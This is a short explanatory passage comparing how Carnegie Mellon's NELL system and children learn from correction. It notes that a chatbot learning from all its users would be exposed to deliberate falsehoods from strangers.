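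Carnegie Mellon likens NELL to a child who needs a little help, but a child can get help within seconds, many times a day. In its first few years, NELL received an average of 2.4 corrections a month for each category or relation.

Social feedback can also pass on a community's mistakes. If everyone around a child calls whales fish, she probably will too. She has some protection against deliberate falsehoods, because much of her early feedback comes from a few people who know her and want her to do well. A chatbot that learned from all its users would lack that protection, because it would be learning from strangers.
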